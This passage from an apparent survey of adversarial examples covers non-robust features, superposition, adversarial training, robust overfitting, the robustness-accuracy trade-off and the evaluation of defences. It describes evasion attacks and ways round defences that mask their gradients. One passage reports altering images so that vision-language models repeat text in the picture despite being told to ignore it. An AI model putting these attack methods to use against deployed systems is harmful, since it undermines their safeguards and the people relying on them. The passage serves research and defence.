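They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

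E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this agreement survives the worst allowed change:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ = 0. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values is 0.01 higher in one class and 0.01 lower in the other, and each has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Nobody could see the difference, and each value alone barely helps to predict the class. But averaging all the values reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.0036, so the average gives the right class about 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 0.031 can completely reverse this signal. Ordinary training rewards a network for using the average because the loss depends only on predicting the correct label.

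To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They rebuilt each training image by starting from an unrelated image and adjusting it until it produced nearly the same activity as the original in the last internal layer of a network trained on adversarial examples. They then used ordinary training to fit a new network to the rebuilt images. It reached a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 48.2% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. When they rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead, clean accuracy was 87.7% and robust accuracy only 0.8%. Changing the images alone therefore produced much of the robustness, without training the new network on adversarial examples.

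Their better-known experiment did the reverse and tried to leave only the non-robust features pointing to the training label. They picked a wrong label for each training image, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary trained network gave that label, and stored the altered image under it. To a person, the resulting training set looks completely mislabelled. For example, a picture that is still obviously of a dog might have the label "cat". For CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget for altering each image was 0.5, or a little over 2 steps out of 255 for each colour value if spread evenly.

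They made two versions. In one, the wrong label was random, so what a person sees in the picture barely helped predict the label. In the other, each image got the label of the next class in the list, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer. They trained a network from scratch on each version and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and fish.

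| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The result for shifted labels is more surprising, because a network that had learned from the visible content would have labelled dogs as the next class. On CIFAR-10, the network instead gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2%. It must have learned mainly from the small alterations, and what it learned was useful on unaltered photographs.

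The experiment also suggests that adversarial examples may transfer because networks trained on similar data learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues used a single network to make the alterations in the shifted set, then trained five network designs on that set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

### Objections and replies

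In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the experiment, with replies. The comments mostly repeated or varied the experiment, which makes the disagreement unusually easy to follow.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of robust features. This can happen with random labels. A change that makes a picture slightly more cat-like goes with the label "cat", and nothing else in the visible content contradicts it. Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random labels but only 6.8% with shifted labels, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the random-label result should be interpreted with caution but that the shifted-label result supports the original claim.

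Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the alterations mattered. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled, with their wrong labels and unaltered pixels. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognised 91% of handwritten digits. Wallace interprets both results as distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an old one. On this view, the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case, and wrong labels can carry a lot of information about the network that produced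 them.

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples teach a new network almost nothing about classifying ordinary images correctly. He built alterations that fooled one network while ten similar networks still gave the right answer. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a new network only 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9%. Even with standard projected gradient descent, the network in this repetition gave more shifted labels (40.4%) than correct ones (23.7%), so how much a network learns from the visible content rather than the alterations depends on the attack and its budget.

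Nakkiran also built a task without any naturally fragile pattern. The images were entirely black or white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. But a network trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly all of them, including the mislabelled ones, became so fragile that a change of 0.01 reversed its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Here the cause was overfitting, meaning the network had fitted the noise in its training set.

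Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted much of this. They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing errors such as overfitting will not remove the problem. They had not meant that all adversarial examples do, or that the data are the only cause. In reply to Wallace, they noted that their result held across different network designs, so the new network could not simply be recovering the old one's parameters. It could only be recovering the old one's features, which would not help on ordinary images unless they were useful. They added that Nakkiran's non-transferring examples also contain a network's wrong answers, yet a new network trained on them learns almost nothing, which distillation alone does not explain.

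This reply is convincing on the narrower claim. The shifted-label experiment shows that standard attacks alter useful patterns, and Nakkiran's results show that other attacks can work without doing so. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts this distinction between adversarial examples that use non-robust features and "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of parameters. Nakkiran also pointed out that the experiment implies a way to corrupt training data, which a later section discusses.

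It is less clear what the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that they are small pieces of larger, recognisable patterns and not just statistical quirks of a dataset. As evidence, it reports that robust networks are a better source of transferable adversarial examples than ordinary networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether patterns extracted from networks trained on labelled images deserve to be called real features.

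### Features that share space

Recent work looks inside the network for the cause. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each concept a network recognises corresponds to a direction in its internal activity. A layer with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. Networks seem to store more features than this by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then a later layer that reads feature j receives

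aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to one feature's reading. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. But suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. An attacker who activates each of those 100 by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the feature's reading, as if the feature itself were fully present.

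Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the training data, the networks stored more of them, and vulnerability generally rose with the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement also matters. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition, which suggests that superposition and vulnerability affect each other.

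Their evidence from a real image network is weaker. Nobody can measure superposition in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's activity into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which the pair interpret as a sign of less superposition. In an ordinary network, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This fits the theory, but they could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness changed.

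Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more precise test. They gave small networks a task in which each class had its own inputs and the correct answer was the class whose inputs had the largest sum. They could therefore recalculate the correct answer after any change. For an ℓ2 budget, the best way to push the network from class j to class k is

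δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the inputs and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. The formula shows how an attack can use inputs that have nothing to do with either class, if their directions overlap with the ones that matter. Projected gradient descent found almost the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the predicted ones (1 means the same direction, and random changes scored 0). When the network had one dimension for each class, so that nothing had to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

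The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs were independent of one another, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The effect was much less clear in larger image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues limited the number of dimensions in the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes it was not aimed at. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap in the last layer therefore seems to explain little about attacks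 on a network with enough dimensions. However, the correlation can also be high without an explicit limit on dimensions. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability, and that the tests on large networks measured overlap in the last layer, not among features in earlier layers.

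Superposition can be combined with the earlier account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered images in the mislabelling experiment contained interfering mixtures of useful features, from which a new network could learn. The theories differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as robust or not based on the data and the allowed changes, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each stores it.

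### How much depends on the data

If fragile, or non-robust, features in the data are part of the cause, it should be possible to make a network rely on them more. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) did this for face recognition in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* by reversing the usual training on adversarial examples. They were studying attacks that reconstruct the faces in a training set from the finished model. After their training, a separate network could identify only 6.5% of the reconstructions, down from 84%, but the model was more vulnerable to adversarial examples. This supports the idea that a network can classify well using patterns that mean little to people, and implies that making a model more robust could expose more about its training data.

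Other recent results suggest that the cause lies in the network itself. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist even for untrained convolutional networks with random parameters. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a network that became fairly robust without seeing any adversarial examples in training. Its units behave like coupled oscillators that pull one another towards alignment, and it is pretrained to predict one altered view of an image from another. On CIFAR-10 it reached a robust accuracy of 76.6% under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Without the pretraining, the oscillator network reached 65.0%, while a standard network with the same pretraining had almost no robustness.

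If these figures hold up, not every network trained on CIFAR-10 has to depend on the dataset's fragile patterns. However, the oscillators start in random states, which makes the gradient harder to estimate, so an attack is more likely to fail even when the network is vulnerable. Habibi and colleagues used attacks that average over this randomness and also ran checks that did not need gradients, but they caution against comparing the result directly with results for deterministic networks.

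## Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training attacks a network while it is learning and trains it on the inputs the attack has altered. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with their one-step attack in 2014, and adversarial training has since become the most widely studied defence against evasion. It takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Researchers still disagree about whether this loss of accuracy can be avoided.

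### Training against an attacker

The standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who trained networks to minimise adversarial risk directly:

min over θ of E[max over allowed δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The attacker chooses δ to raise the loss, and the training program chooses θ to lower it. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so the program alternates between them. For each batch of images, it:

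1. holds the parameters fixed and runs projected gradient descent on every image, from a random starting point within the budget;
2. computes the loss on the altered images, using the original correct labels;
3. uses the gradient of that loss to update the parameters, as in ordinary training.

The program then discards the altered images. The network will have changed by the time the same photograph comes up again, so the program alters the photograph again to attack the updated network.

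The third step ignores that changing the parameters also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for ordinary networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on altered images fell steadily anyway. They also had evidence that their attack came close to the maximum. When they attacked the same image from 100,000 random starting points, the searches ended at very different altered images with nearly the same loss. A rare, much worse change could still exist that gradient searches do not find.

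On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%. The same design reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training. Network size mattered a great deal. Small networks that could learn to classify handwritten digits gave every image the same label when trained against projected gradient descent. A robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary outside the box of allowed changes around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

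The attack used in training also has to be strong. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained against the fast gradient sign method learned to handle its narrow range of altered images but had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Testing with a one-step attack can hide this weakness. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, although any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey.

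Adversarial training is slow because each step of the attack needs its own gradient calculation. One-step training is faster, but its robust accuracy can suddenly collapse to almost zero while clean accuracy stays high. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and no extra data. On CIFAR-10, the best multi-step version reached a robust accuracy of 50.5% in 7,027 seconds, and a carefully designed one-step method reached 50.0% in 2,605 seconds. Both figures are for accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Another fast method averaged 32.5% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one run had probably collapsed.

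### TRADES

Mądry's objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the error rate on unaltered inputs. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an allowed change could push across its decision boundary. For the road-sign classifier described earlier, the natural error is 0.05 and the boundary error is 0.40.

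Their method, TRADES, trains on a smooth stand-in for each part. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a score f(x) whose sign gives the answer, it solves

min over f of E[φ(f(x) · y) + max over allowed δ of φ(f(x) · f(x + δ)/λ)]

where φ is a loss that is large when its argument is negative. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second rewards giving an altered input the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is correct. A small λ puts more weight on this stability, and a large λ puts more on clean accuracy. With more than two classes, the second term measures how far the predicted probabilities move, using a quantity called the KL divergence. As *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out, it has a weight β in front, so a larger β favours robustness.

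Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with inputs spread evenly along a line, where the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that has learned the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and an attacker cannot raise its error rate. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as λ grows and towards the second as λ shrinks.

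TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with at most about 47% for earlier defences. Most of this improvement turned out to depend on when training stopped.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually train until they fit the training set perfectly without getting worse on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks do get worse, and called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept improving. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, it fell from 37.3% to about 14.5% under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

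The peak of 56.8% matches the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had published for TRADES against the same kind of attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, it fell to 49.4%. They concluded that stopping Mądry's original method early could match nearly all the improvements that later methods had reported. For this comparison, they chose the stopping point by its score on the test set, which inflates the result slightly, but the published TRADES figure had the same advantage. Pan and Yao avoid this problem by setting aside some training images to choose the stopping point.

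Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large parameters and several ways of varying the training images, but none clearly beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled images could produce a better network at some points in training, but the network's performance fluctuated widely. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Another remedy is to keep a running average of the parameters during training. In Pan and Yao's tests, this raised the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5% but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%.

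*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging only partly relieve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the training objective. The attacker usually maximises the same loss that the network minimises, but this loss is only a stand-in for classification errors. The paper proposes giving the attacker a separate objective, based on the margin between the correct label's score and the others. In its experiments, this eliminated robust overfitting.

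### More data and larger models

A network that resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones may need more training examples. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple theoretical models. Not all of the extra images need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large unlabelled collection of images, and the robust network then trains on both this collection and the original set. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), this improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

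Researchers can also generate the extra images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss, a mixture of clean and adversarial performance. For generated images as good as real ones, the formula is

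L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Lower-quality images raise both B and E, so adding more of them cannot fully make up for their lower quality.

The formulas implied that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this by training a network less than a third the size, which scored about one point higher with the same training computation. Their best network trained on 500 million images and reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a weaker attack.

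The same formulas predict that robust accuracy on this test will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Using their answers and GPT-4's, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some looked like another class to people as well as to the network. If people would get all the other attacked images right, their average accuracy would also be about 90%. The panel was small and its members had a stake in the result, but the finding undermines an assumption behind the usual budget, that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct label.

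Pan and Yao also question such records because some of the hundreds of millions of generated images may be so similar to the test images that the scores overstate how well the network would do on new data.

Newer work has measured how much computation adversarial training takes for text. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger language models learn more from each adversarial example, but each round of training also takes more computation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the computation needed to cut an attack's success rate to 10% on classifiers built from language models of different sizes. The amount changed with model size, and the trend became steeper as models grew. Networks trained against a weaker attack did not reach the target at any size, much as Mądry and colleagues had found with images.

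### Must robustness cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that the two are necessarily at odds in a simple artificial task. The proof relies on faint, useful patterns of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues later looked for in photographs. In the earlier example, the average of 3,072 faint values gives the right class about 99.7% of the time until an attacker reverses them. Suppose the data also contains one strong feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and that the attacker cannot reverse. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, attacked or not, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by nearly five points. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) points out that in such tasks this loss remains even with unlimited data and the best possible classifier.

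*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that robustness need not reduce accuracy if the classes are well separated. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearer class makes no errors, even when inputs are changed by up to r. The two theorems are compatible because random noise makes the classes overlap in the artificial task, so the separation condition does not hold there.

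Which case photographs resemble is therefore an empirical question. Even if their classes are separated, the theorem shows only that a good classifier exists, and a network may be unable to represent it or learn it from the available images. Nakkiran takes roughly this view. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), he attributes the lost accuracy to models that are too simple for the robust task. The small networks that gave every digit the same label fit this explanation, as does the rise in both clean and robust accuracy as networks and training sets grew. The paper also questions whether the loss of accuracy is inherent to adversarial training. It builds on a result that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty on the decision boundary, and analyses how that boundary behaves.

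### The gap in practice

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It covers four tests, including CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to a matched ordinary model | Mean gap, exact matches only |
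|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

Bunzel found a match for 184 of the models, but 94 of these are approximate. Where nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for a design, Bunzel used a related design instead. For example, one large network common in robustness research is matched with a much smaller relative. Since larger networks tend to be more accurate, this probably understates the accuracy lost in making the network robust. The most robust model on the ℓ2 test scores 0.17 points above its stand-in, but this is poor evidence that making it robust didn't reduce its accuracy.

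On CIFAR-100 the error seems to go the other way. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel reports as 20.21 points below its stand-in. That would put the stand-in at 95.34%, exactly the figure Bunzel gives for it on CIFAR-10, whereas the typical matched network on CIFAR-100 scores 80.75%. Bunzel appears to have used a CIFAR-10 result in the CIFAR-100 comparison, so the 14.0 points from exact matches is the safer estimate, although it is based on only ten models.

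The averages also mix old and new methods. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 test have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, about 2.3 points below the 96.0% typical of the matched ordinary networks. Some of the improvement over older methods may come from extra training data. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published work with varying training methods, and a fairer test would retrain both versions of each network on the same images. The best ordinary model of any design scores 99.5%, so someone who replaces it with one of these robust models loses nearly six points on average.

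### Other budgets and distances

Adversarial training lowers the loss only for the changes that the attacker can make during training. A smaller budget of the same kind allows a subset of those changes, so protection carries over to it. The objective does not reward resistance to a larger budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that budget. Gilmer and colleagues later broke this defence by ignoring its budget.

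Robustness under one distance measure guarantees little robustness under another. If a CIFAR-10 network resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, it is certain to resist ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one input value. That is far below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A network that resists every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 is certain to resist ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. Networks can do better than these minimums, and the digit classifier kept fairly good accuracy against quite large ℓ2 changes, but robustness needs to be tested separately under each distance measure.

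The same is true of changes without a distance limit. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The networks became more robust to patterns with a different structure but not to patterns in new colours.

### Larger training sets and more computation at inference

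Adversarial training takes so much compute that researchers have looked for robustness from scale alone. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks included overlaid patterns, pasted objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4 points. At those rates, going from the smallest training set to the largest would help about as much as a single tenfold increase in model size. Larger models tended to have more training data, however, so these simple trends do not separate the two effects. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more data.

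These attacks mostly applied preset changes rather than searching for the worst one for each model, so the results are closer to a test of natural shifts than of adversarial risk. Howe and colleagues found that, without explicit safety training, larger language models were not consistently more robust.

A model can also spend more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning made many text attacks on language models less likely to succeed. It helped much less against altered images, where the success rate of attacks on one model fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning tested.

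McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, proposed that extra computation helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input. In one experiment, they told three models that answer questions about images to ignore any text in a picture, while an attacker altered the picture to make the model repeat that text. They measured the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher loss means a less successful attack. The instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with extensive adversarial training, but made almost no difference for the model with some adversarial training (7.0 and 7.2). The attack succeeded despite the instruction on the model with no adversarial training.

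The three models differed in more than their robustness, and each result averages only two runs. Another test by McDonald and colleagues is better controlled because it changed one part of a single model. Longer reasoning did little for the original model, but it helped significantly after they adversarially trained the part that processes images. The less robust models also benefited from extra computation when the researchers gave the attacker a smaller budget.

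## How robustness to altered inputs is measured

Nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy of a large network, because that would mean finding the worst allowed change to every test image. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still gets right. When the attack fails on an image, a change that would have worked may still exist, so the measured figure is only an upper bound. A certificate, a mathematical guarantee that a later section explains, gives a lower bound:

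certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the leaderboard of that name, reports that the lower bound is often far below the true value. The two bounds nearly meet for one small CIFAR-10 network trained to be easy to certify. The leaderboard lists its certified accuracy as 32.24% and its accuracy under attack as 32.64%. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, so it would have little practical use.

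In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works, and a single working attack is enough to refute that claim.

Some researchers report the median size of the smallest change that fools the model, instead of the model's accuracy against changes up to a fixed size. A weak attack inflates the median too, because it finds larger changes than necessary.

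### Defences that hid their gradients

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can look strong just because it makes the gradient useless. This is called gradient masking. Suppose a classifier with two labels scores the correct one 5 points above the other, which gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.7%. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the gap becomes 500 points and the wrong label's probability is about 10^−217. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the usual loss also becomes zero. Each image still gets the same label as before, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable, but projected gradient descent has no gradient to follow.

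Croce and Hein (2020) found a similar problem in a published CIFAR-10 network, described in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Nearly all the entries of the network's gradient were zero. Dividing its scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, made the same attack far more effective.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner looked for this problem in nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attackers, and none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design itself made the gradient hard to use. They found three causes and a way round each:

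- Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker keeps the step when running the model but substitutes a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- Others change the image or the network at random, so one gradient calculation is a poor guide. The attacker averages over many random draws.
- The remaining defences pass the image through a network many times, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

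These methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the original papers. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defences, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last, which protected a classifier of handwritten digits. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the papers also proposed adding. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept a robust accuracy of 47%, in line with its original claim.

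### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether this change had produced better defences, they picked thirteen recent ones from three leading conferences. They circumvented all thirteen and found that most added no robustness. They contacted the designers of every defence, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

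Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they were not showing only their successes.

The attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without accounting for how the new defence differed. In five of the thirteen cases, part of the problem was a loss function that did not properly measure the attack's success, so an attack could reach the highest possible loss and still leave the model's answer correct. Some tests also attacked only part of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues consistently used simpler attacks than the original papers had, usually close to plain gradient descent on a better loss. Several papers had claimed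 that adding adversarial training made their defence stronger, but the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then cause abrupt changes in the network's output, which makes the gradient unreliable. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. A standard set of attacks later cut this to 18.50%, and repeating the set's only gradient-free attack cut it to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of another network with the same defence to 0.16%.

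### Checks on an evaluation

Many of these mistakes leave signs in the results. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lists checks that researchers can run on their own attacks, including these:

| What should happen | What it suggests if it does not |
|---|---|
| An attack with many steps beats a one-step attack | The longer search is getting stuck |
| Attacks that use gradients beat attacks that do not | The defence is masking its gradients |
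| A larger budget raises the success rate, which eventually reaches 100% | The search is failing, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The attack stopped too early |
| The attack works on a similar model without the defence | The attack itself may contain a mistake |
| Random noise succeeds less often than the attack | The attack is missing changes that are easy to find |

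The guide also asks designers to release their code and trained models. This would save a lot of work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them. If a defence refuses to classify suspicious images, its designers should also report how often it refuses ordinary ones.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their list of checks is neither necessary nor sufficient. A worthless defence could pass every check, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences then known, did not pass them all. Croce and Hein found that even papers that had tried to follow the guide overestimated robustness. They blamed this on the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence.

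### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Each has a different job:

1. The first is a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps, shortens them when progress slows, and then continues from the best image it has found. It tries to raise the usual loss.
2. The second runs the same search on a different loss, which multiplying the scores by a constant cannot affect.
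3. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and sees how the model's scores respond. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

The loss in the second attack is built from the model's scores z, where y is the correct label:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

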